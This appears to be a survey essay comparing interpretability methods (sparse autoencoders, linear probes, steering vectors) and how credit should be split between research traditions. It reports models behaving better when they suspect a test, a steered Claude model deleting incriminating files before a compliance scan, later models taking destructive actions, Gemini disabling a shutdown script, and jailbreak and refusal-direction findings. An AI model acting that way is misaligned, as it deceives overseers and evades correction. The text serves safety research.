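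The researchers trained on about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts used one of four jailbreaks. Some of the harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as count its words. The unfamiliar data came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and innocent instructions that they had left out of training.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

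To test whether the SAE had lost information, the researchers trained a linear probe on its reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. The probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so some of what the SAE discarded was useful for recognising new kinds of harmful request. Other explanations may also apply. The SAE's dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as signs of harm, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not steer it towards the right ones. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case a probe limited to a few features would do worse even with a perfect SAE.

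The SAE did help before the comparison began. One of its best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other differences in format, which probably improved the linear probe too. The final scores therefore understate the SAE's contribution, although a simpler tool might have found the same differences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) reports that methods without SAEs were similarly good at finding accidental patterns and faulty data, and that adding SAE probes to a collection of standard classifiers brought no consistent gain.

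SAEs have done better in some comparisons. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues on detecting biology-related misuse, in which SAE features had a slight advantage when the classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But they also cite work at Apollo Research in which linear probes were better at detecting deception. For a known kind of misuse with labelled examples, the evidence favours the linear probe, which also takes less compute because it needs no dictionary.

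### Prompting wins at steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing ways of detecting concepts and steering models towards them. The methods compared included SAEs, Linear Artificial Tomography, supervised steering vectors, prompting and fine-tuning. One of the researchers, Potts, defends interpretability against its sceptics.

In the steering test, a model receives an instruction, such as to write a poem, and the method has to make it work in a concept, such as baseball. A language model then gives the reply 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency (f), following the instruction (i) and including the concept (c). The overall rating is their harmonic mean:

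rating = 3 / (1/f + 1/i + 1/c)

A fluent poem with an awkward mention of baseball might score 2 for fluency, 2 for following the request and 1 for using the concept, for a rating of 1.5. Fluent chatter about baseball with no poem would score 2, 0 and 2, for a rating of 0. A method therefore cannot get a high rating by pushing the concept so hard that the model no longer does what the user asked.

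Wu and colleagues found that prompting did best at steering, followed by fine-tuning, and that SAEs were not competitive. In the detection test, simple directions such as the difference of means were strongest, and SAEs again did worse than simpler methods. The steering result doesn't favor representation engineering either, because a prompt asking for baseball worked better than its vectors.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the SAE features had failed because their labels were poor. The labels in the original test came from Neuronpedia, where a language model describes each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took labels from posts that users had tagged by topic on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They treated each feature as a small probe and looked for the tag it predicted best, so a feature active mainly in posts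 tagged "baseball" would get that label. They filtered out features with weak matches or little influence on the output, then tuned the steering strength for each remaining feature separately.

On several forums, the selected features got about the same average rating as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, had in the original benchmark, but they still rated below prompting. A random sample of features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in the original test, which supports the view that careful selection improved the results.

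The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score comes from the original benchmark's concepts and the new SAE scores come from Stack Exchange topics. Prompting's rating also rose when Jørgensen and Hansen reran it on the new topics, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA's might have risen too. They also dropped any topic without a well-matched feature. Their results show that good features can steer well, but a developer who needs to control a particular behaviour may find that the dictionary has no good feature for it. A developer with enough tagged examples to select a feature could instead use them to compute a difference of means.

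Side effects are another problem. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested steering with 300 features in each of four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Statistics computed before steering partly predicted which features would act inconsistently or disturb unrelated ones, but the most useful statistic differed between models.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They add that prompting is a hard baseline to match because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Prompting's advantage matters less in safety work, where a developer may doubt that the model will follow instructions, or may want to change something instructions cannot reliably change, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

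### Measuring whether an SAE is any good

Researchers could respond to these defeats by building a better SAE, but they would need a way to recognise one. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compare SAEs on indirect measures, most of them collected in a test suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of these measures in three ways. He scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, followed the scores of SAEs as they trained, and used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that he could calculate how well an SAE had recovered those features.

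Two of the measures failed. In one, Spurious Correlation Removal, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man. They then delete the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. When Chanin deleted 500 features, the score fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On the artificial data, deleting many features made the score negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality.

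The other failed measure, Targeted Probe Perturbation, tests whether deleting the features for one class, such as a profession, damages the probe for that class but not the probes for other classes. With 50 features deleted, a typical SAE scored 0.094, and two SAEs would have had to differ by at least 0.083 for a single comparison to reliably separate them.

The most reliable measure was a set of probing tests on 113 datasets, based on Kantamneni's work. A difference of about 0.01 in accuracy was meaningful on these tests. But even with this measure, it was hard to distinguish close variants of one design, which are what researchers usually compare. In nine of the settings Chanin examined, the same four variants were trained three times, and a different one scored highest each time.

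Some published improvements to SAEs may therefore be noise, and researchers may have missed real ones. This uncertainty gives little reason to discount the SAEs' earlier losses, since neither the harmful-intent test nor AxBench uses the two failed measures. The measure that held up best also comes from a study in which SAE probes did not consistently outperform simpler probes.

### Steering along a path of features

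An SAE feature at one layer is only part of a circuit, so the contests so far leave open whether connected features would do better. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tried this in August 2026. Their method draws a connection between two features in successive SAE layers if both are active on the same input and their directions are at least slightly aligned, with a cosine similarity above 0.1. It then scores each connection:

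specificity = share of target prompts with the connection − share of contrasting prompts with it

If a connection appears in 40% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, its specificity is 0.35. The researchers kept the 30 best connections, averaged the directions of their features at each layer, and used the averages as steering vectors at all these layers at once.

The comparison covered CircuitSteer and eight other methods, on two models and four behaviours. A method succeeded if it lowered the score for the unwanted behaviour by at least 0.02 without making the text incoherent, as measured by perplexity. The table gives the reductions for five of the nine methods, with a dash where no setting met both conditions. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) steers selected attention heads along directions found with probes.

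| Model and behaviour | Prompting | Difference of means, several layers | RepE reading vector | ITI | CircuitSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, toxic web text | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 2B, toxic comments | – | – | – | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 2B, anger | – | 0.041 | 0.091 | 0.230 | 0.135 |
| Gemma 2B, sycophancy | – | – | – | – | 0.057 |
| Llama 8B, toxic web text | 0.110 | 0.114 | – | – | 0.128 |
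| Llama 8B, toxic comments | 0.021 | 0.060 | – | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| Llama 8B, anger | – | 0.038 | 0.147 | – | 0.091 |
| Llama 8B, sycophancy | 0.202 | – | – | 0.356 | 0.156 |

CircuitSteer was the only method to succeed in all eight cases, and it had the largest effect in three. ITI had the largest effect in four but failed in three others. A developer who wanted one method for many behaviours might prefer CircuitSteer, but a developer who wanted to suppress a single behaviour would have to try several methods. Each case used only 100 test prompts, and the researchers reported the best steering strength for each method, so all the figures may somewhat overstate the methods' effects.

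Connecting features across layers did not always help. In Llama, a version limited to one layer reduced sycophancy by 0.193 at the strength used to compare variants, compared with 0.128 for the full method, and it disturbed the text less. For sycophancy in Gemma, only the full method succeeded.

"Circuit" is also a loose term for what the method finds. It links features that are active on the same inputs and have similar directions, which Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge only approximates a causal connection. Two features with similar directions at different layers may represent the same information, carried forward by the residual stream. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, patched activations to establish which heads in GPT-2 influenced which. CircuitSteer also needs examples with and without the behaviour, as a difference of means does. Its results suggest that SAE features can work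 well for building steering vectors, but provide little evidence about the value of tracing how a model computes something.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The comparison closest to real safety work took place in 2025, when Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a severe case. Anthropic gave the model 100 honeypots, staged scenarios that tempt it to do something wrong, such as destroying evidence of its own misconduct. It did nothing wrong in any of them, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, the new model also remarked on being tested.

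To see what training had changed, the researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation rose most. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only while the model was reading the prompt, so the features could not simply have been reflecting the model's own remarks about tests.

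The researchers then chose 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness:

| Where the vectors came from | What they seemed to represent |
|---|---|
| Four SAE features that had become more active during training | Fake or suspicious content; fictional content; machine-generated text; rationalism and AI safety |
| Six SAE features found by other means, such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test | The surreal; fantasy; the hypothetical; imagination and illusions; tests from fate or God; living in a simulation or dream |
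| Four contrastive pairs of prompts | Fictional or real scenario; hypothetical or current situation; being tested or having a conversation; being tested or no such statement |

Each contrast vector came from two short prompts, such as a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers suppressed the 14 vectors one at a time by subtracting each at every token.

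All 14 made the model mention testing less often. Most made it misbehave in 1 to 5% of the scenarios or not at all, and the highest rates were 8 to 9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model then mentioned testing somewhat less often but never misbehaved.

In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had been leaking a company's techniques to students. It learned that a compliance scan was due and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete them. When the researchers suppressed the vector that represents being tested, as opposed to having a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that evaluation awareness can influence a reply without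 appearing in it.

The effect varied by test. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from none to one or a few cases, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40%. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, with or without suppression. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the improvement over earlier models, since Sonnet 4.5 still behaved better than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots even with the most effective vector.

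### Did the vectors cause the misbehaviour?

The misbehaviour might show how the model acts when it believes a situation is real, or subtracting the vectors might have caused it directly. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how much the scenario seems like a test and one for concern about ethics, and that it is (4, 3). Subtracting 3 times a pure test vector, (1, 0), gives (1, 3). The model no longer suspects a test but keeps its concern for ethics, so any misbehaviour is evidence of how it would act if it thought the situation was real. If the vector is really (1, 0.8), the result is (1, 0.6). The model has then also lost most of its concern for ethics, so its misbehaviour is only weak evidence of this.

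Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the SAE features do not seem to be about ethics. The ten random features rule out a different explanation, that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. They are weaker evidence against the first explanation, since a random feature would seldom have much to do with ethics.

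A direct effect on behaviour, separate from evaluation awareness, is hardest to rule out for the feature for fake or suspicious content. It promotes words such as "fraud", and a model that represents fraud less strongly might be less likely to object to it. The vector contrasting fictional and real scenarios has no such obvious link. Yet when another AI model conducted longer audits over several turns, suppressing either vector increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, and the strongest effects were well beyond those of random features. Because the two vectors are so different, their similar effects are modest evidence that evaluation awareness was responsible.

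Steering may also have impaired the model more generally. It deleted the files without reasoning aloud about whether it should, which was unusual. The researchers suggested that the vector might have led it to take every available action without much thought, or made its reasoning worse.

They also looked for evidence that did not depend on steering. They collected 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model and checked whether four of the SAE features predicted which would be bad. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. The 8 to 9% figure is therefore a good reason to distrust the original score of zero, but a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

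### A pair of sentences against a dictionary

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls the audit a success for simple methods. The company's interpretability team reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and that SAEs did not beat it despite all the research on them. The team had expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like evaluation awareness.

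Anthropic made this comparison while auditing a model, however, and did not design it as a fair test of the two methods. It scaled all the SAE vectors to the same length but multiplied the contrast vectors by a constant, which left their lengths unequal. It also tuned the strengths by hand. In the longer audits, one vector of each kind stood out. The evidence supports a tie at least as well as a clear win for contrastive pairs. Even a tie would weaken the case for SAEs, because training a dictionary for a large model takes far more computing than using a pair of sentences that anyone can write.

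Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things researchers did not know to look for. The audit partly supports this view, because comparing versions of the model turned up features for fake and fictional content without anyone specifying evaluation awareness as a target. But the model already stated its suspicions in most of its replies, so the researchers could have found the problem by reading them.

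Anthropic also used a method that does not examine activations at all. It exaggerates the difference between the outputs of a new model and an old one:

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

If the new model gives a word a logit of 3 and the old model gives it 1, setting α to 1 raises the logit to 5. With Sonnet 4 as the old model, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing more often than the ordinary version, sometimes in scenarios where the ordinary version had not mentioned it at all. Even for discovery, then, SAEs have alternatives that take less compute, although this method shows only what a model has become more likely to write.

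The audit did not use circuit analysis. Anthropic did not know how evaluation awareness influenced the model's choices and suggested that later research might use circuit-finding methods to explain it. The model might intend to fool its evaluators, or recognising a test might only remind it of its principles, which would be harmless. Suppressing a vector cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the model would behave worse without the vector in both cases.

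### Mixed toolkits in 2026

Anthropic continued to combine the two kinds of tool. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three methods used in that audit: SAE features, emotion vectors and an activation verbalizer (a model that describes activations in words). Anthropic analyzed the model's internals partly to study overly aggressive and destructive actions.

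The SAE features had labels such as "security bypass", "rootkit/backdoor" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to find which features mattered for a particular action. Gradients estimate how much the output would change if a feature were slightly stronger or weaker. This is quicker than patching features one at a time, but it gives less direct evidence that a feature caused the action.

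The emotion vectors are concept directions that researchers compute by contrasting the model's activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. In earlier work on these vectors, Anthropic described a scenario in which a user reports taking a dose of a substance. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, activation increased along the "afraid" direction and decreased along the "calm" direction. The vectors also predicted a model's preferences among 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people.

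According to *White-Box Interpretability*, steering Mythos Preview towards positive emotions increased its destructive actions, while steering it towards negative ones reduced them. This may be because negative emotions make the model more hesitant, but that is a guess. The finding is useful either way, because a developer might otherwise assume a more cheerful model is safer.

Anthropic also monitored the model's internals during training. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that used SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress to check samples of training transcripts. Anthropic listed the concepts in advance and used contrastive pairs to find matching features, and it repeated this procedure for Claude Opus 4.7. This was a top-down search through a dictionary built bottom-up. The obvious alternative would be a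 probe or a difference of means computed from the same pairs, and the harmful-intent test gives good reason to expect it to do well.

Anthropic reports that two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that Mythos 5 was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This helps with diagnosis, because a developer can explain the rule better to a model that does not recognise that an action is forbidden, but that will not be enough for a model that recognises the rule and breaks it. "Aware" is an interpretation, though, since an active feature for transgression does not show that the feature affected the model's choice.

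Evaluation awareness also remained a problem. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this had affected its behaviour only modestly. Someone reading the transcripts could count these remarks, but would need access to the model's activations to find out whether it also recognised tests without mentioning them.

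## How credit should be divided

The Sonnet 4.5 audit used both contrastive pairs and SAE features, so supporters of either tradition can claim it. They can also disown work on SAEs, which Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing on AI Frontiers, listed among the failures of mechanistic interpretability and Wehner and colleagues listed among the methods of representation engineering. Comparing the two records requires a rule for assigning results that treats failures and successes the same way.

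### Four rules

Writers on both sides rely on at least four rules, usually without stating them:

| Rule | A result counts for representation engineering if | A result counts for circuit analysis if |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Researchers measured or changed a direction, or another pattern across many neurons | Researchers measured or changed particular components or the connections between them |
| Purpose | They used the model's internals to monitor or control it | They used the model's internals to explain its behaviour |
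| Descent | The ideas or the people came from representation engineering | The ideas or the people came from circuit analysis |
| Need | Without representation engineering, the result would have been absent, later or worse | Without circuit analysis, the result would have been absent, later or worse |

The unit rule is the easiest to apply because anyone can check what the researchers measured. But both traditions now work with directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the 2024 study that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, calls its SAE's decoder vectors "feature directions". Adding more of one is the same operation as adding a steering vector. Under the unit rule, SAE steering therefore counts for representation engineering, and so do the results in which simpler methods outperform SAEs.

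The purpose rule matches how some researchers describe their fields. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it produces, and Wehner and colleagues define representation engineering as manipulating representations to control behaviour. Others don't separate the two purposes. Sharkey and colleagues want to understand networks to reach engineering goals, and Zou and colleagues wanted representation engineering to provide both understanding and control. The choice of definition greatly affects the record. Under Wehner and colleagues' definition, the monitors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not representation engineering, because they are probes that only read activations and don't manipulate them.

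Descent is harder to establish, because ideas and people can come from different places. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". Two define it by method, as either causal explanation through a model's internals or any study of those internals. The other two define it by community, as either work by a particular group of researchers, many of whom came to the field through concern about AI risk, or interpretability research of any kind. The language researcher Jacob Andreas remarked in 2024 that the label seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but did not class the paper he credited with the technique that way.

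The need rule comes closest to what a funder wants to know, but nobody can rerun history without one of the traditions. The shares may also fail to add up. If a result required both traditions, each can claim all of it, and if either would have been enough, neither can claim any. Game theorists solve the adding-up problem with the Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

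credit for R = ½[v(R) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(C)]

Suppose a monitor would catch 40% of attacks with neither tradition, 70% with representation engineering alone, 50% with circuit analysis alone, and 90% with both. Each tradition's credit is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to the other. Representation engineering gets 35 points (the average of 30 and 40) and circuit analysis gets 15 (the average of 10 and 20), which together make up the 50-point gain. Head-to-head tests, such as the one on harmful intent, help estimate such numbers for single methods, but nobody has all four for a whole research tradition.

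### Concept directions before representation engineering

Under the descent rule, much of the credit for concept directions goes to neither tradition. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors partly to the word-vector arithmetic that Mikolov and colleagues made popular in 2013. That arithmetic had precursors in distributional semantics, which studies words' meanings through the contexts they appear in. Later critics found that the geometry of word vectors reflected a word's frequency more than its meaning. In 2015 Alec Radford and colleagues did similar arithmetic on the internal codes of an image generator. They took the code for a smiling woman, subtracted the code for a woman with a neutral expression, added the code for a neutral man, and got pictures of a smiling man.

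Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in 2016. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of an image network, without changing the network, and found that the classes became easier to separate in later layers. At about the same time, language researchers were using probes to look for grammatical information. They soon found that many probes seemed to extract more from random word vectors, used as a baseline, than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that these criticisms also apply to recent probes, including SAEs.

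Been Kim and colleagues came very close to the later idea of a concept direction in 2018. To study the concept "striped" in an image classifier, they collected activations for striped images and for random ones, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them. They then tested whether the concept mattered for a class such as "zebra":

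sensitivity = ∇g(h) · v

where g(h) is the network's zebra score as a function of the activation h, and the gradient ∇g(h) gives the direction in which that score rises fastest. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 1.0, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The researchers reported the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. Their method therefore started from a human concept, used contrasting examples, produced a direction and checked its influence on the output, five years before representation engineering had a name.

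Yanai Elazar and colleagues added a test by removal in 2021. They projected a probe's direction out of a language model's activations and measured how much worse the model performed. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction for truth without using labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a probe to minimise

loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

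where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities the probe gives to the two statements being true. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. One that answers 0.5 both times is also consistent, but its loss is 0.25, so training favours a probe that commits itself.

Two methods from 2023 then brought steering to large language models. In inference-time intervention, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head, chose the heads whose activations best separated true from false answers, and shifted those activations towards the truth as the model wrote. This method is already hard to classify under the unit rule, because it selects components and then moves them along directions. Alex Turner and colleagues' activation addition needed only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and steered the model with the difference between their activations. Zou and colleagues describe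 activation addition as the culmination of a series of blog posts that began with a maze-solving network. In one of those posts, adding a "top-right vector" made the network head for the top right of the maze.

### What the 2023 paper added and what it named

Zou and colleagues presented their work as building on this history. They said it differed from activation addition because it combined reading with control, and because it trained changes into a model's weights as well as applying them to a frozen model. Their unsupervised readings averaged 82% accuracy on six tests, compared with 69% in the results Burns and colleagues had published, although the gain ranged from 2 to 29 points across the tests.

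A larger contribution was to apply one procedure to a long list of safety problems. Some of the results anticipated later work at the AI companies. Adding a "happiness" direction to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B raised its compliance with 500 harmful instructions from 0 to 100%, while adding a "sadness" direction left it at 0. Anthropic later found, similarly, that positive emotions made Claude Mythos Preview more destructive.

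The paper also inspired RMU, its training procedure led to circuit breakers, and Apollo Research used instruction pairs from the paper for its deception probe. The descent rule and the need rule both support giving the paper substantial credit for all three, regardless of their quality.

Yonatan Belinkov, who had written a review of probing, welcomed "Representation Engineering" in 2023 but complained that it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. The current version of the paper cites his review, along with work by Alain and Bengio, Kim, Li and Turner. His complaint was common at the time. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe language researchers making similar criticisms of the mechanistic interpretability community, which until mid-2023 published mostly on blogs and forums.

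The name "representation engineering" spread quickly. By February 2024, *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presented mechanistic interpretability and representation engineering as complementary halves of one subject, with probes for truthfulness in the second half. A year later, Wehner and colleagues drew on more than 130 papers for their survey. They describe the 2023 work by Li and by Turner as the initial work of the field, although both came before its name, and note that others call the field activation engineering or activation steering. Because the name also covers earlier work, the record of representation engineering looks larger than what followed from the paper that introduced the name.

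The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has widened too. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe he did so to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which researchers were beginning to distrust. Hendrycks and Hiscott counted saliency maps as a failure of mechanistic interpretability, even though the field had defined itself in opposition to that method. The forum post *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* says that the term now covers any use of a model's internals to understand, explain or predict its behaviour, and that people call the original project "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. A reader who thought it perverse to include linear probes was told that they do belong, and was given a link to the posters at a 2026 workshop.

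### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that each model's refusal of harmful requests depended on one direction in activation space, and that changing the activations along that direction changed whether the model refused. This matters for safety because it shows that refusal training can offer little protection when anyone can download and modify a model.

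Both traditions have a claim to *Refusal in Language Models*. Wehner and colleagues include it in their survey of representation engineering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls it "our paper" and uses it as an example of a mechanistic claim that predicts the effect of an intervention. Nanda, one of its authors, is a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability. For its methods, however, *Refusal in Language Models* cites Burns, Zou and Nina Rimsky on contrastive pairs. On the difference of means, it cites Rimsky again, Nora Belrose, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark.

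The finding counts as representation engineering under the unit rule, since it concerns a direction and no particular attention heads or neurons. Under the purpose rule it would count as circuit analysis, because the researchers set out to explain a behaviour whose mechanism they considered poorly understood. It even fits the narrower of Saphra and Wiegreffe's two technical definitions of "mechanistic", which requires causal evidence about a model's intermediate representations but not a circuit.

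Applying the need rule means asking how much of the finding was already available. In 2023, Zou and colleagues, working on a related question, used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model. The direction separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, even when a jailbreak had made the model comply. The model therefore still represented the request as harmful, and something else must have determined whether it refused. The researchers then strengthened the harmfulness signal wherever it appeared. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 65% to 84% under a hand-written jailbreak and from 16% to 83% under an automated one, while compliance with harmless requests without an attack fell from 94% to 88%.

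This experiment showed, in only one model, that a direction representing harmfulness could influence refusal. Arditi and colleagues identified a direction for refusal itself and showed that the pattern held across many models. Their result looks like a substantial extension of representation engineering by researchers from the circuit analysis tradition. They probably did not need circuit analysis to find it, though the work may have required researchers who wanted to know how refusal works.

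### Probes, audits and feature steering

Anthropic's production probe has the most mixed origins. For linear probes, Cunningham and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio, Zou, Burns and two more recent papers. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the work on the probe's method, was earlier the first author of an influential paper on SAEs. At Google DeepMind, János Kramár, first author of the paper on the Gemini probes, had previously worked on a fast method for finding which model components matter for a behaviour.

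The basic method of linear probing dates from 2016, before the 2023 paper, and does not require an SAE or a circuit. Cunningham and colleagues describe their weighted loss as closely related to another group's work on probes. The deployed probes are therefore strong evidence that top-down methods are useful, but weak evidence that the probes depended on the research programme launched in 2023. Hendrycks and Hiscott did not claim credit for the probes, and their list covers results that "we" had obtained since the original paper.

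Credit for the Sonnet 4.5 steering depends on whether it follows the method or the people. The method was a form of activation addition, a representation engineering technique, but Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, also co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*. Google DeepMind considers the project one that mechanistic interpretability researchers were best placed to do, even though it was not mechanistic interpretability. By its account, the project began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the team had to keep experimenting to find out what was going on.

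Steering also had fewer good alternatives here than usual. Google DeepMind notes that better data or fine-tuning often solves a problem, but realistic tests are hard to build when the model can recognise text written by another model. The need rule therefore supports giving some credit to steering as a method and some to a team with long experience working on model internals. It supports giving less to SAEs, which helped show what training had changed but did not provide a clearly better vector.

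SAE feature steering is the reverse case, since the steering is ordinary but the direction comes from bottom-up work. Contrastive pairs can usually find a direction for a concept someone can name, so the SAE isn't needed there. But SAEs can also find features that nobody thought to look for, such as the sarcasm features in OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, which contrastive pairs could not have found without a hint.

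The table applies the rules to these cases and to two easy ones. "RepE" stands for representation engineering.

| Result | Unit | Purpose | Descent | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | RepE | RepE | RepE | RepE |
| Indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 | Circuits | Circuits | Circuits | Circuits |
| Refusal direction | RepE | Mostly circuits | Ideas from RepE and earlier work; people from mechanistic interpretability | Probably RepE's methods |
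| Production probes | RepE | RepE, if monitoring counts | Ideas mostly from earlier probing; some people from SAE and component research | Neither, for the basic method |
| Sonnet 4.5 steering | RepE | RepE | Ideas from activation steering; people from circuit analysis | Steering, and a team used to working with internals |
| SAE feature steering | RepE | Both | Mostly circuits | SAEs, if nobody has named the concept |

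The unit column favours representation engineering in every row except the circuit itself. It therefore supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on which kind of tool has been useful. But they also want to know which research community to fund, and the last two columns matter more for that question. In those columns, much of the credit goes to research on probes and word vectors that belongs to neither side, and some goes to people who trained in the tradition that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to shrink.

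### Levels of analysis and uses of internals

Zou and colleagues wrote that representation engineering is "not applied mechanistic interpretability". They were making a point about levels of analysis, and history supports them in one respect. Probes and concept activation vectors are older than transformer circuit analysis, so they cannot be applications of it. A developer can also still build a good probe without tracing any components.

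Google DeepMind's interpretability team divides the subject by a different principle. It asks whether a method uses a model's internals, and whether its purpose is to understand the model:

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Model internals |
| Does not use them | Black-box interpretability | Standard machine learning |

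One of the team's investigations shows why the bottom row deserves attention. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They used neither representation engineering nor circuit analysis to make this diagnosis.

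The scheme does not classify work by level of analysis, so it does not contradict Zou and colleagues, but it does split their field in two. Reading a truthfulness direction to explain why a model gives false answers counts as mechanistic interpretability, while using the same direction to block false answers counts as "model internals". A circuit and a concept direction belong in the same category if researchers use both to explain something. The scheme is convenient for a team that started with reverse engineering and now does much probing and steering, but it also describes the team's work accurately. The team says that SAEs concern representations more than mechanisms.

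As a way of dividing credit, the scheme has the same weakness as the purpose rule. Google DeepMind classes the Sonnet 4.5 steering as "model internals but not interpretability" because Anthropic used the vectors mainly for control. But Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness to find out how the model would act if it did not suspect a test, and the Google DeepMind team's own definition of interpretability includes questions about how a model is likely to behave. By that definition, the audit could equally be classed as mechanistic interpretability, although it used no circuit.

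## What the record implies for research effort

A developer who wants to catch a known kind of misuse can go by the record and use a probe. A funder has a harder decision, because the money pays for results that don't exist yet. Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing on AI Frontiers, went directly from the record to the funder's decision, saying that a field's track record should determine how much attention it gets. They complained that too much of the attention mechanistic interpretability received was due to Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers.

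This step assumes that the two sides put in similar effort, that they were trying to produce the same kind of thing, and that past returns predict future ones. It also treats average returns as marginal returns. If forty researchers have already built the easy probes, the forty-first may add little, even if the first forty added a lot.

### How much effort each side has had

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, roughly estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, which aims at measurable safety tasks, and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. On these figures, reverse engineering has 1.7 to 6.7 times as many researchers, which would make the bottom-up record look worse.

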